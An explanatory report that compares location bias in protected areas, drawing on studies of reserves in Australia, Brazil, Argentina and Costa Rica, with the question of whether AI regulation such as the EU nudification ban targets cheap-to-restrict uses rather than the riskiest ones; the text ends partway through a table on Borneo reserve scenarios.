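# Does AI regulation concentrate on cheap-to-restrict uses rather than the riskiest ones?

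## What does it mean for protection, or regulation, to go where it costs little?

A protected area is a stretch of land or sea where a government limits fishing, farming, mining or building so that wildlife can persist. Conservation scientists have long suspected that governments choose places that few people wanted for those purposes. The laws that governments are now writing for artificial intelligence (AI) may follow the same pattern, with the strictest limits applying to uses that earn little, while the products that bring in most of the money, and possibly pose most of the danger, face only light requirements.

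In 2012 Australia created the Coral Sea Commonwealth Marine Reserve, which covers about 990,000 square kilometres. Devillers, Pressey and colleagues estimated in *Reinventing residual reserves in the sea* that boats took an average of 8 kilograms of fish per square kilometre per year there between 1950 and 2000, compared with a world average of 278. The most profitable fishery in the area uses longlines, and the reserve forbids longlining only in the poorest waters for it.

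In the AI example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in July 2026 to ban systems that produce realistic nude or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, often called nudification. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, published by Indicator, a publication on digital deception, examined 85 websites that sell such images. Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions* puts their estimated combined revenue at about $36 million a year. That is roughly one five-thousandth of the generative AI market, which You and Bye (2026) put at close to $200 billion a year in *An update on AI's most important number*.

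Neither case proves a bias. Even if reserves were placed at random, some would fall in little-used waters, and Devillers and colleagues grant that a remote reserve might keep future fleets out of a wilderness. The EU also had a reason for the image ban that was unrelated to revenue, since its regulation classes such images as sexual violence and abuse. It might have banned them even if cost had played no part. To find a bias, a researcher has to look at many places or uses, including the ones that governments left alone, and test whether cost predicts which ones they chose after allowing for how much protection each one needed.

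### Terms from conservation

A residual reserve is a protected area on land or sea left over because it has little commercial value. Governments have an obvious motive to create such reserves because their opportunity cost is low. Opportunity cost is the income or other benefit that people give up when someone restricts an activity. A trawling ban has a high opportunity cost for a crew that loses its best ground, but almost none where nobody trawls.

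Keeping that cost low is sensible, and conservation planners do so on principle. They decide what they want to save, then look for the cheapest set of places that saves it. Devillers and colleagues argue that problems start when the objective is missing or vague. Fishing and drilling produce income from the ocean and also do much of the damage to it, so a government that looks only for cheap places to protect will avoid the places where the damage occurs. A target in square kilometres makes this easy, because a square kilometre of empty ocean counts as much as one of busy coast.

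Location bias is a systematic difference between the places governments protect and those they don't. Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, tested the common saying that parks are "rock and ice", and found that most of the 147 countries they studied tend to protect land that is steeper, higher and farther from roads and cities. This pattern alone doesn't show why governments protect that land. Joppa and Pfaff thought cost could be an adequate explanation, but their data covered terrain and distance, not motives.

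Location matters because it changes the additional effect of a protection or rule, which is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Conservation papers usually call this "impact". *Making parks make a difference* (Pressey, Visconti and Ferraro, 2015) defines it by comparing the state of a protected area with the state it would be in had nobody protected it. For example, two forest parks of 100 square kilometres each might both lose 1 square kilometre of trees over ten years. One is on a mountain, where loggers would have taken 2 square kilometres without protection. The other borders a growing town that would have cleared 40. Both parks look equally healthy, but protection saved 1 square kilometre of trees in the mountain park and 39 in the park by the town.

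A park in a place where wildlife is under threat can also achieve little, if parks can't do much about that threat. Pressey and colleagues give the example of the African elephant, which is threatened mainly by demand for ivory. Protected areas have limited direct effect on that demand. A threat is abatable if the protection or rule in question could reduce it. It would be unfair to accuse a government of misplacing its parks because they failed to stop a threat that no park could stop, and the same applies to AI rules.

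### From parcels of land to uses of AI

The comparison between the two fields runs term by term.

| In conservation | In AI law |
|---|---|
| A parcel of land or sea | An AI use or capability |
| Its value for farming, fishing or mining | The revenue it earns |
| Threat to species | Risk to people |
| Reserve category | Strictness of the rule |
| Loss that the reserve prevents | Harm that the rule prevents |

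The comparison between protecting land and regulating AI is loose in places. Parcels of land exist before anyone protects them, and a map shows them all, but there is no equivalent list of AI uses. One analyst might count "image editing" as a single use while another splits it into a dozen, and that choice changes how many uses count as cheap or costly to restrict.

A deeper difference is that fishing both earns the money and kills the fish, whereas the most profitable uses of AI may not be the most harmful. A nudification website does serious harm but earns almost nothing, while a tool that writes spreadsheet formulas might earn a great deal and hurt hardly anyone. A government that keeps protected areas out of the good fishing grounds more or less automatically leaves the threatened fish unprotected, but one that avoids expensive AI rules may or may not be leaving dangerous activities unregulated.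 Only evidence about particular rules can show whether it is.

Conservation also has a scale for the fourth row of the table. The International Union for Conservation of Nature sorts protected areas into categories I to VI, and lower-numbered categories permit less human intervention. A rough scale for AI has four levels of strictness, rising from disclosure to safety duties, licences and bans. Disclosure rules require a company to publish or report something but otherwise let it carry on. Safety duties require it to test for risks, reduce them, or both. A licensing rule requires it to get permission before it starts.

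*Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) lists the AI Act's own risk tiers as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal, and explains that they depend on a system's intended use and potential harm. These labels shouldn't be the measure of risk in a test for bias, because they record what lawmakers decided, so every banned use would count as very risky just because it was banned. Strictness also differs from coverage, which is how often and in how much detail legal and policy documents address a risk or sector, since a government can write about a danger at length without forbidding anything.

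### Uses and capabilities

The nudification ban restricts a use of AI. The European Union wrote in the preamble that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability to generate or manipulate images. Virtual try-on apps and medical simulations stay lawful if they expose no intimate parts or if the person shown has explicitly consented.

The text bars companies from putting an AI system on the market if its purpose is to make the forbidden images. If the images are only a foreseeable and reproducible result of what a system can do, its provider may still sell it with reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training that makes the system refuse such requests. The same provision therefore bans an app built to undress people but works more like a safety duty for a general image generator.

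Finding flaws in software is a capability, and much harder to restrict. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. The ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also make the model better at patching flaws. A law against the capability would therefore restrict the coding model itself and every programmer who pays for it, whereas a law against breaking into other people's computers restricts only the people who break in.

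Capability rules are therefore expensive almost by definition, which can mislead anyone testing for bias. If lawmakers mostly regulate uses, they will seem to prefer cheap targets even if they had some other reason, such as that a forbidden act is easier to describe in a statute than a forbidden skill.

Lawyers draw a related distinction between models and systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes that a model is only the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and their architecture. A system is the product someone builds around the model. Different companies often handle the two, so the boundary affects who owes which duty, and a blurred boundary can leave a duty unenforced or with the wrong company. The AI Act applies to both, according to its scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

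A law that regulates AI models also needs a way to specify which ones it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses several triggers, including the cost of the computing power used to develop a model, its score on tests of abilities such as finding software vulnerabilities, and its number of commercial users. Laws often use computing power to define a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawmakers who use this trigger deliberately select models that were expensive to build. But the opportunity cost of restricting a model is what people would give up because of the restriction, not what the model cost to build.

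### Cheap for whom?

Companies lose sales under a restriction and spend money complying with it. You and Bye report that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $105 billion by August 2026. A rule that reduced this by 1% would cost them about $1 billion a year, some 29 times the estimated revenue of all 85 nudification websites. Some of the compliance cost is unintended. The European Union conceded in its July 2026 regulation that late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight had made the AI Act more burdensome than expected.

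When a service is banned, the public loses its use, and the revenue it earned can be a poor guide to the size of that loss. People may depend on a free tool that earns its maker nothing. Banning it would barely affect the company's accounts but would hurt everyone who used it. The public would lose little of value from a ban on nudification, provided that the exceptions for medicine and clothing work. If flaw-finding models were banned, it would lose help in repairing the software it relies on.

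A politician who imposes a restriction also risks angering industries, losing votes and fighting with colleagues. Large, remote reserves are in many cases the only way for countries to meet their conservation commitments "at minimal cost and political risk", as Devillers and colleagues put it. Political risk need not follow money very closely. A small fishing fleet in a closely contested district may frighten a minister more than a rich company with few local employees, and few politicians expect to lose an election for offending the owners of nudification websites. If politicians respond mainly to political risk, revenue is only a proxy for what motivates them.

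### Three claims that can come apart

The suspicion that AI regulation goes where it costs little contains three separate claims. The placement claim is that when AI activities are equally risky, the ones that are cheaper to restrict face stricter rules. The omission claim is that the highest AI risks have no binding limits. The low-effect claim is that AI restrictions mostly forbid things hardly anyone was doing or would have done.

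An imaginary country has four popular uses of AI. Controlling power grids and advising amateur chemists are equally dangerous, and both are very dangerous. Sorting job applications and grading school essays are only mildly dangerous. Grid control and sorting job applications earn a lot of money, while chemistry advice and essay grading earn almost nothing.

Suppose parliament bans chemistry advice and essay grading, and puts grid control and job sorting under safety duties that force companies to change how they work. The placement claim is true, because at each level of danger the use that is cheaper to restrict gets the harsher rule. The omission claim is false, because both of the very dangerous uses have binding limits. The low-effect claim is also false, because the bans end two popular activities.

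Suppose instead that parliament bans job sorting and essay grading but leaves the grids and the chemists alone. The worst risks then have no binding limit, so the omission claim is true. But cost makes no difference, because the law treats equally dangerous uses alike, whether restricting them is cheap or costly. Once again, the law stops things that many people were doing.

Or suppose the law orders the makers of all four to run a safety check that they already ran and meant to keep running. The highest risks then have a binding limit, and the uses that are cheap to restrict face the same rule as the costly ones. Of the three claims, only the low-effect claim is true, because the law forbids only skipping the check, and no maker was skipping it.

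The nudification ban targeted a use of AI that was easy to restrict but also widespread. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026), a watchdog group's investigation of the Apple and Google app stores, found that the apps returned by searches for terms such as "nudify" had 483 million downloads and lifetime revenue of a little over $122 million, or about 25 cents a download. Downloads don't show what people made with the apps, and only about 40% of the apps could undress women in the investigators' tests. Still, Lakatos cites a Save the Children survey in Spain in which one in five young people said that someone had targeted them with a fake nude while they were minors. The ban's additional effect is less certain, because the websites that Lakatos studied had already adapted to two years of platform moderation, legal action and regulation.

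## Do protected areas really go where they cost little?

Joppa and Pfaff tested the "rock and ice" saying one country at a time. Earlier global studies had ignored borders, although each country creates its own reserves for its own reasons. They divided the 147 countries with at least 100 square kilometres of mapped reserves into squares one kilometre across. For each square they recorded elevation, slope, distance to roads and cities, suitability for farming, and the number of species in the surrounding ecoregion, a large area with similar habitats and wildlife.

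For each country, they then fitted a statistical model that uses these six features to predict whether a square lies inside a reserve. If a government had placed its reserves at random or picked a representative sample of its land, the features would not help predict this. If steep squares are more likely to be in a reserve than otherwise similar flat ones, slope becomes a significant predictor.

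The table gives the number of countries in which each feature was significant. Its last two columns compare strict reserves (IUCN categories I and II) with less strict ones (III to VI) in the same country.

| Feature | Reserves have more of it than other land | Reserves have less | Strict reserves have more of it than light ones | Strict reserves have less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 107 | 25 | 67 | 28 |
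| Elevation | 88 | 52 | 64 | 32 |
| Distance to roads | 108 | 26 | 63 | 38 |
| Distance to cities | 107 | 33 | 60 | 39 |
| Unsuitability for farming | 76 | 56 | 53 | 46 |
| Species richness | 50 | 80 | 43 | 45 |

In 107 countries, protection favours steep land. In 25 it favours flat land, and in the other 15 slope doesn't predict which land is protected. Joppa and Pfaff checked each split with a sign test. If countries were equally likely to favour steep or flat land, a split as uneven as 107 to 25 would occur far less than once in a billion tries. The split for distance from roads is just as lopsided. But reserves can keep roads out, whereas they don't change the slope of the land, so some of the distance from roads may be a result of protection.

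The farming result is weaker. A fair coin would produce a split as uneven as 76 to 56 about one time in ten, so Joppa and Pfaff did not count it as a significant trend. This is a problem for the view that cost explains the pattern, because suitability for farming is the feature closest to opportunity cost. But the model estimates each feature's effect while holding the others fixed, and steep or remote land also tends to be poor farmland, so the estimates for slope and distance may include much of the effect of farming suitability.

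The last row of the table shows that more countries give disproportionate protection to their species-poor ecoregions than to their species-rich ones. This counts against the idea that the preference for high, steep land might just be good conservation because that land holds the most species.

To measure the size of the bias, Joppa and Pfaff used the model to estimate each square's chance of being in a reserve from its features. The average chance was 24% for land inside reserves and 8% for land outside. In the median country, the chance for protected land was 3.0 times the chance for unprotected land. Giving more weight to countries with larger networks narrows the gap, to 32% against 14%. This ratio measures how much the two kinds of land differ, in either direction. A country that put all its parks on flat farmland would also have a high ratio, so the ratio means little without the counts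 in the table.

The study's comparison of strict and light reserves is its closest parallel to the placement claim about AI, because it concerns how severe a rule is as well as whether there is one. Strict reserves are on higher and steeper land than light ones, and farther from roads and cities. This difference is much smaller than the one between protected and unprotected land, with a median ratio of 1.3, so most of the bias comes from the choice of whether to protect land and only a little from the choice of category. Joppa and Pfaff warn that strict parks may get credit for forest that survived because nobody wanted the land. If a stricter category also means more effort from managers, they are trying harder where the threat is lower.

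### Remoteness, farmland and scenery

In *Opportunities drive the global distribution of protected areas*, Baldi, Texeira and colleagues (2017) compared low cost with other motives a government might have for protecting land. They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 66,555 cells, each half a degree of latitude and longitude across, and mapped the share of each cell protected under IUCN categories I to IV. Then they trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict that share from nine variables. They rated each variable by shuffling its values and measuring how much worse the predictions became.

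Isolation, measured as travel time to the nearest city of more than 50,000 people, scored highest at 34.6, followed by population at 19.9 and attractiveness to tourists at 12.7. Suitability for crops averaged only 3.1 worldwide, but its score differed greatly between regions.

| Region | Strongest predictor of protection | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and Caribbean | Isolation | 47.4 |
| North America, Australia and New Zealand | Crop suitability | 39.6 |
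| Middle East and North Africa | Number of animal species | 36.1 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Isolation | 34.1 |
| West Europe | Crop suitability | 32.7 |
| East Europe and Central Asia | Crop suitability (isolation almost equal) | 21.2 |
| South-east Asia and Oceania | Distance to international borders | 19.7 |

Farmland matters most in Europe and in the region that groups North America with Australia and New Zealand, while remoteness matters more in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. This makes some sense if remoteness determines whether anyone can profit from the land, and soil matters only once roads and markets are close. It would also explain why a single global figure for farm suitability is weak. Baldi and colleagues add that isolation, low population and poor cropland often go together, and that the random forest reduces this overlap between variables but can't fully remove it.

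The scores measure how well a variable predicts protection, but not whether protection rises or falls with it. Baldi and colleagues found that the more heavily protected land had fewer animal and plant species in every region except South-east Asia and Oceania. The score for animals in the Middle East and North Africa is therefore not evidence that land there was chosen for its animals.

In Baldi and colleagues' results, tourism is the strongest alternative to cost as an explanation for where parks go. Governments created many early parks for scenery, hunting or national pride, and parks near borders can help a state assert sovereignty. Mountains make good scenery, so some of the tilt towards steep land may have nothing to do with its price. A protected landscape can also earn money, and Baldi and colleagues cite about $1.5 billion a year from visitors to the Lake District National Park in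 England. However, their measure of attractiveness is shaky. They divided the number of photographs posted online from each place by its population, so a sparsely populated place scores higher than a crowded one with the same number of photographs. They also acknowledge that parks draw photographers, so a high score may be a result of protection rather than a reason for it.

### Before and after 2004

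A bias in the world's total stock of reserves could reflect century-old choices of scenic but unproductive land, even if governments have since learned to choose better. Venter, Magrach and colleagues (2018) checked this in *Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations* by separating reserves created before 2004 from those created between 2004 and 2014. For each group, they tested whether protection followed threatened vertebrates (animals with backbones, such as mammals and birds) or land with a low opportunity cost for farming.

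Neither old nor new reserves targeted places with many threatened vertebrates, and both appeared to avoid land that farmers could use. Expansion in the later period added 85 threatened vertebrate species to the reserve system. If governments had targeted the threatened vertebrates not yet in the system, they could have added 3,086 species with the same area of land, or 2,553 at the same cost.

Governments could have covered 30 times as many species without giving up any more farm income. Avoiding farmland kept reserves out of some places valuable for wildlife, but a tight budget can't explain why they missed so many animals that were affordable to protect. Governments must also have paid little attention to which animals lived where. Nearly 200 governments acting separately would never match the ideal plan used in this comparison, but with a gap of 30 times, even an imperfect plan could have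 covered many more species.

Venter's other work suggests that official priorities had some influence. In the conference presentation *The future of protected areas and threatened species*, Venter estimated that a place was less likely to be protected as its farming cost rose (an effect of −0.75) and more likely as more conservation templates, which map priority places, included it (0.26).

Later evidence is consistent with the 2018 study. Jantke and Mohr examined nine countries from every continent between 2011 and 2020. Those countries added 170,000 square kilometres of reserves on land and 3 million at sea. According to the University of Hamburg's *New publication on evaluating protected area systems* (2024), they found little evidence that governments had deliberately chosen the ecoregions with too little protection.

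### Australia's marine reserves

At sea, researchers can measure cost more directly, because there are records of what fishing fleets caught and where. Devillers and colleagues first looked at the ten largest marine reserves that governments had created or announced by 2013, which made up more than half of the world's protected sea area. They could estimate past catches for six. The Coral Sea had the lowest catch. Four others had catches of 14 to 20 kilograms per square kilometre a year, and the Marianas Trench reserve in the Pacific had 171. All six were below the world average of 278.

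That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few rich patches of sea pull the average up. The richest in the data yielded 711 tonnes per square kilometre. A patch chosen at random might well fall below the average too, so it is fairer to compare reserves with the waters that the same government left open.

Devillers and colleagues made that comparison for Australia. In late 2012 the national government added more than 2.3 million square kilometres of marine reserves, for a total of about 3.1 million. The reserves then covered more than a third of the country's waters and formed the largest national network in the world. Over the previous eleven years, catches per square kilometre had been 5.6 to 13.9 times as high in the areas that stayed open to fishing as in those that became reserves.

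The same pattern appears within the network. Some of the new reserves ban fishing altogether (no-take zones), while others allow trawling, longlining or drilling for oil and gas. In every region except the north, past catches were 2.7 to 15 times higher in the permissive zones than in the no-take zones. In the north, the no-take zones had the higher catches. Joppa and Pfaff found a difference in the same direction between strict and light reserves on land, but it was far smaller.

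Protection is also biased towards deeper water. Most of Australia's fishing and drilling takes place on the continental shelf, the shallow seabed around the land. Government scientists divide the country's seas into bioregions, areas with distinct wildlife and seabed. No-take zones cover 2.3% of the median shelf bioregion, compared with 16.4% of the median bioregion elsewhere. Off the central part of the east coast, the new network did not add any no-take zones on the shelf or the upper slope below it. The only two marine reserves already on that stretch of shelf covered 1 and 4 square kilometres.

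The oil and gas industry lost even less. No petroleum permit, well or area offered for exploration lies inside a no-take zone or a habitat management area, the next strictest kind of reserve in the network. The government had also identified 45 "key ecological features", places that scientists valued for unusually rich or productive wildlife. The median feature has 60.7% of its area in reserves of some kind, but less than 1% in no-take zones.

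One defense of the network is that deep water has its own wildlife, which also deserves protection, and that Australia had promised to represent all depths and bioregions. It did protect part of nearly every bioregion. But the government set no minimum amount for any of them, so it could meet the goal while protecting only a sliver of a heavily used bioregion and half of a little-used one.

### Brazil and Argentina

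National studies can show in more detail than global maps how governments chose sites for protection. *The residual nature of protected areas in Brazil* (Vieira, Pressey and Loyola, 2019) compared each Brazilian reserve with the municipality around it. It measured how intensively people had used the land before the government protected it, so that low use caused by protection would not be mistaken for a reason the site was chosen. The reserves were overwhelmingly on land that people had used little. The bias towards steep ground was small, and most reserves had the same mix of slopes as their surroundings, so a researcher who looked only at slope would have missed the bias towards little-used land.

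Vieira and colleagues write in Science Trends' *Bias In Brazil's Conservation Efforts* that biases in the placement of protected areas are striking in all of the country's six major natural regions except the Amazon. Within the Amazon, reserves resemble the land around them. But 70% of Brazil's protected land is in the Amazon, while coverage in the other regions hardly reaches 10%. This concentration could itself be a way of keeping protection away from the more developed parts of the country. Whether the Amazon reserves count as biased therefore depends on whether they are compared with nearby land or with the whole country.

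Tomba, Kuemmerle and colleagues (2026), in *Economic priorities shape protected area placement*, modelled how suitable Argentina's land is for intensive farming, the main competitor for conservation land there. The land that governments newly protected between 1934 and 2022 was consistently less suitable for farming, and this bias did not change over the period. It was strongest in the most productive farming regions and in the strictest categories of reserve. This is the clearest evidence on the question that Joppa and Pfaff's farming result left open, because Tomba and colleagues measured the land's value to its main competing user and still found a pronounced bias.

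Izquierdo's *Agriculture adjustment, land-use transition and protected areas in Northwestern Argentina*, an older regional study, suggests how this happens. It describes modern farming expanding into the best land, particularly the dry forests, while grazing retreated from marginal areas. Most of the new reserves were created where land use was declining, and the most threatened ecoregions went unprotected.

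*La red de Áreas Protegidas en la Argentina* (2025), a national inventory, found that reserves cover 10.41% of the country's land, but that those in the stricter IUCN categories, I to IV, cover only 2.22%. Reserves on land cluster in regions that are marginal for farming, while those at sea lie mostly in outlying waters of geopolitical interest, which fits the sovereignty motive that Baldi and colleagues describe. Natale (2026) puts total coverage slightly higher, at 11.06%, and reports that only 42% of the country's key biodiversity areas (sites identified as important for the survival of species) have protection. *Nature representation in South American protected areas* identifies the grassy and wooded plains of eastern Argentina and Uruguay, which are farming country, as the continent's largest area of high priority for new reserves.

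### Places that break the pattern

The United States as a whole protects high, steep and remote land, but Joppa and Pfaff note that its National Wildlife Refuges tend to be on lower ground with better soil and higher productivity. They explain that the refuge system aims to protect breeding birds that need particular habitats. The agency therefore can't substitute land that lacks those habitats.

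The pattern also differs by reserve size. Nature Needs Half's *How to Protect Half* (2018) summarises research that confirmed the bias of large reserves towards wild places but also found, to the researchers' surprise, many small reserves in places rich in species. These small reserves protect at least part of the range of many animals and plants that live nowhere else. Measures based on area give them almost no weight, because one desert park can be larger than hundreds of them combined. Some of the evidence for bias therefore reflects where most of the protected area is, more than where governments have created the most reserves.

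Joppa and Pfaff found no link between the size or direction of the bias and a country's population, population density or GDP. Reserves are on flatter land than average in 25 countries and nearer to roads in 26. Judging by the refuges, global comparisons may explain so little partly because agencies with different purposes choose different land within the same country.

### Why governments choose such places

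International targets give governments a reason to focus on how much area they protect. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main treaty on protecting wildlife and habitats, agreed to protect 17% of land and 10% of coastal and marine areas by 2020. In 2022 they raised the goal to 30% by 2030. The 2010 target also called for reserves in places important to biodiversity, but area is much easier to measure. The Hill's *42 percent of world’s protected areas were added in last decade* reports a United Nations assessment that found 16.64% of land and inland water under some form of protection, just short of the 17% goal, while about a third of key biodiversity areas had none.

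*Targeting global protected area expansion for imperiled biodiversity* estimates that if governments met the 17% target on the cheapest land available, the number of threatened vertebrates with adequate coverage would rise by only 6%. If planners considered species as well as cost, they could cover five times as many for only 1.5 times the money.

The 6% figure holds even if governments spread the new reserves across all ecoregions. Pressey and colleagues explain why spreading them this way doesn't prevent the problem. Ecoregions are large and varied, so a government can fill its quota with land that nobody wants. The fertile valleys in the same ecoregion, which have different species and face far greater threats, may get no reserves.

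Deadlines also encourage governments to protect remote areas. A reserve in busy coastal waters can take years of negotiation with fishing crews, ports and energy companies, whereas a remote one can add half a million square kilometres at once. Devillers and colleagues cite a projection that the world would reach 10% marine coverage by 2025 if governments kept creating giant reserves, but not until 2054 otherwise. France, Britain and the United States all have distant overseas territories whose waters count towards their national totals. The same pressure exists on land, where coverage was 17.29% in July 2024, according to *Global prioritization schemes vary in their impact*. Reaching 30% by 2030 means increasing the protected area by almost three quarters in about six years.

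The bias predates targets and deadlines, though. Argentina was already protecting poor farmland in the 1930s, decades before the treaty, and Venter and colleagues found the same pattern in reserves from before 2004. At most, area targets reward a habit governments already had and let them present the result as success.

The older and better-supported cause is that governments avoid conflict with people who use the land or sea. For most countries researchers have to infer this from maps, but in Australia they can compare the plans with what the government did. In 1998 the government adopted principles for a comprehensive and representative network of protected areas. Devillers and colleagues conclude that it abandoned them when they would have led to unacceptable conflict with industry. Even on the Great Barrier Reef, where the 2004 zoning plan guaranteed protection for a minimum share of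 every bioregion, planners arranged the closures around existing trawling. Although the reserves in the new national network had cost the industries very little, the government that took office in 2013 still suspended the network's management plans and ordered a review.

There is a case for avoiding contested places. *Adversarial procurement in two value space*, from the London School of Economics, treats conservation as a competition with rivals who want the same sites. A low price may mean only that nobody else is bidding, so it is a poor sign of good value. But the sites where protection would make the most difference may also be the hardest to keep protected. A park that a government abandons after ten years of lawsuits and protests may save less than an unremarkable one that lasts. Even remote reserves can lose protection, however. Baldi and colleagues point out that new roads and hardier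 crops can make cheap land valuable, and that governments have then weakened the legal protection of existing reserves, especially in North America, Australia and New Zealand.

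## How much protection does this bias lose, and what has reduced it?

The amount of forest left in a park doesn't show how much the park saved, though people often judge parks that way. *Protected Areas' Impacts on Brazilian Amazon Deforestation* gives two examples. Many people call Costa Rica's protected areas a success because they are almost fully forested, but that forest might have survived without protection. One group of researchers judged the parks of Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, unviable because so much forest disappeared there between 1996 and 2002, but Kalimantan might have lost even more without the parks.

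Comparing forest inside reserves with forest outside them can overstate the protection, because the land outside tends to be flatter and closer to roads. If a mountain park loses 2% of its forest over twenty years while unprotected forest across the country loses 20%, the comparison suggests that the park saved 18% of its forest. But if unprotected forest on equally steep and remote slopes lost only 5%, the park saved just 3%, and the other 15 percentage points come from the terrain.

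Researchers can correct for this with a method called matching. They divide the forest into small plots and record the features that affect how likely each plot is to be cleared, such as slope and distance to a road. For each protected plot they find an unprotected one with nearly the same features, then compare how much forest the two groups lost. As *Effectiveness of Strict vs. Multiple Use Protected Areas* points out, the result is only credible if the researchers have included every important feature. For example, if parks tend to have poor soil and nobody recorded it, researchers will still credit the parks with saving forest that farmers didn't want to clear.

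Andam, Ferraro and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring the effectiveness of protected-area networks in reducing deforestation*, matched protected forest in Costa Rica with similar unprotected forest. They estimated that, without protection, people would have cleared about 10% of the protected forest between 1960 and 1997. Conventional comparisons overstated the avoided deforestation by more than 65%, which would put it above 16%. More than 39% of that apparent benefit was therefore due to the parks' location.

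Andam and colleagues also checked whether protection had pushed clearing into neighbouring forest, and found the effect negligible. Their conclusions held up when they tested how far an unmeasured feature could have distorted the estimate.

The 10% is an average, and the same legal protection was more effective in some places than in others. Costa Rican parks saved more forest where the pressure to clear it was greater, such as near the capital. *Evaluating Interactions of Forest Conservation Policies on Avoided Deforestation* reports that reserves closer to cities and roads were significantly more effective in both Costa Rica and Brazil. This requires good enforcement, because legal protection alone will not stop a farmer with a road to the market from clearing forest.

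Matching shrinks the estimated benefit of reserves but usually doesn't eliminate it. In Colombia, *Effects of spatial autocorrelation and sampling design* found that deforestation was 40% lower inside reserves than at matched sites, with the largest effect in the Caribbean region and the smallest in the Orinoco and Pacific regions. *Protected areas reduce deforestation and degradation and enhance woody growth* matched each reserve in African woodlands separately and also found a benefit.

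The answer can depend heavily on which unprotected land researchers compare with the reserves. Arriagada, Echeverria and Moya (2016), in *Creating Protected Areas on Public Lands*, studied Chile's reserves from 1986 to 2011. The reserves had 4.7% more forest cover than similar private land, according to a summary in *Emerging Evidence on the Effectiveness of Tropical Forest Conservation*, but hardly any more than similar public land. If the Chilean state was already keeping loggers and farmers off its own land, making that land a reserve would have added little protection.

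### Threats that a reserve can stop

Most of this research covers land. At sea, *Quantifying biases in marine-protected-area placement relative to abatable threats*, by Kuempel, Jones and colleagues, examined whether governments had put reserves where reserves could reduce threats to wildlife. It used 12 threats with data for both 2008 and 2013. It classed fishing, structures on the seabed and trampling on the shore as abatable, meaning that a reserve could reduce them, but not threats that start on land or have many scattered sources.

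Researchers averaged the abatable threats in each of the world's 232 coastal ecoregions and classed the half with the higher averages as high-threat. By 2013 countries had protected 9% of their national waters, but only 21% of that protected area was in high-threat ecoregions. Low-threat ecoregions had 3.8 times as much protected area overall and 6.3 times as much in the strictest reserves (IUCN categories I and II). The researchers then simulated a network of the same size with randomly placed reserves, and found that the real network gave high-threat ecoregions 59% less protection. The imbalance had recently worsened, since only 9.4% of the area that countries added between 2008 and 2013 was in high-threat ecoregions.

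The results for individual countries are more favourable. Kuempel and colleagues scored 20 leading countries by subtracting the protected share of each country's low-threat waters from the protected share of its high-threat waters. Fourteen had positive scores, and 13 did significantly better than random placement would have. The seven that did worse were Canada, Chile, China, Ecuador, New Zealand, South Africa and the United States. The world total depends on area, so a few countries can still pull it down, and the United States alone has several of the largest reserves on Earth.

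Australia had the highest score of all, 0.26, even though Devillers and colleagues found that its reserves avoided the waters where fleets caught most of their fish. Scale probably explains the difference. Ecoregions are large, and Kuempel and colleagues treated each one as uniformly high- or low-threat, so a reserve in a low-threat part of a high-threat ecoregion counts as protection against a threat. Their main results also include reserves that allow some fishing. Devillers and colleagues' catch records are a better test of whether the reserves constrained fishing. Some of the 13 countries that beat random placement might score worse on that test too.

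### The case for cheap places

A government can protect more land for the same money by buying where land is cheap, but this saves more forest only when the price is lower by a larger factor than the share that would be cleared. Suppose its budget covers either 100 square kilometres of lowland forest, where farmers would otherwise clear 40%, or 1,000 square kilometres of mountain forest, where they would clear 2%. The lowland reserve would save 40 square kilometres of forest and the mountain reserve 20. If farmers would have cleared 5% of the mountain forest, the mountain reserve would save 50.

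*Targeting global protected area expansion for imperiled biodiversity* is the source of the 6% estimate for meeting the 17% target on the cheapest land. Venter and colleagues used planning software to test this option worldwide, measuring cost as lost farm income. The cheapest plan cost $4.9 billion a year and raised the number of threatened birds, mammals and amphibians with adequate coverage from 603 to 852, out of 4,118. The 6% gain is in percentage points, from 15% to 21% of these species.

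Giving some weight to threatened species as well as to cost raised the annual cost to $7.4 billion and the number of species gaining protection from 249 to about 1,245. The first improvements are inexpensive, but costs climb as the plan approaches full coverage, and adequate protection for all 4,118 species would cost $42.5 billion a year. Raising the target in steps from 17% to 30% of each country by buying more cheap land increased costs steeply and still did little for threatened species.

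The study's cost estimate leaves out management and any use of land other than farming, so $7.4 billion is too low as a total bill. The study also counts a species as adequately covered once enough of its range is in reserves (all of it for species with the smallest ranges, a tenth for those with the largest), whether or not anyone would have damaged that habitat. Coverage therefore doesn't measure the additional effect that Andam and colleagues estimated.

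Another argument for putting reserves in places that are easy to protect is that those places may not stay safe. Kuempel and colleagues take this argument seriously, although they want more reserves in threatened waters. Large areas where ecosystems still function are almost impossible to replace, and many are vulnerable to fishing fleets that haven't arrived yet. A government can close such an area now with little conflict, but later it would have to fight an established industry. Devillers and colleagues reply that remote reserves are worthwhile only if they can be shown to produce better long-term results than dealing with urgent threats first.

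In *Comparing expedient and proactive approaches to the planning of protected area networks*, Macdonald, Cushman and colleagues (2024) used a forecast of forest clearing on Borneo between 2010 and 2020 to design two sets of reserves, each covering 17% of the island. One set was on valuable land with the lowest risk of clearing, and the other was on valuable land with a high risk. They then estimated how much of the landscape the Sunda clouded leopard, a forest cat, could still move through.

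| Scenario for Borneo | Share of landscape connected for leopards |
|---|---|
| Forest as it was in 2010 | 29% |
| Forecast clearing, including inside existing reserves | 15.2% |
| Existing reserves lose no forest | about 16.6% |
| Existing reserves plus new ones on low-risk land | 17.0% |
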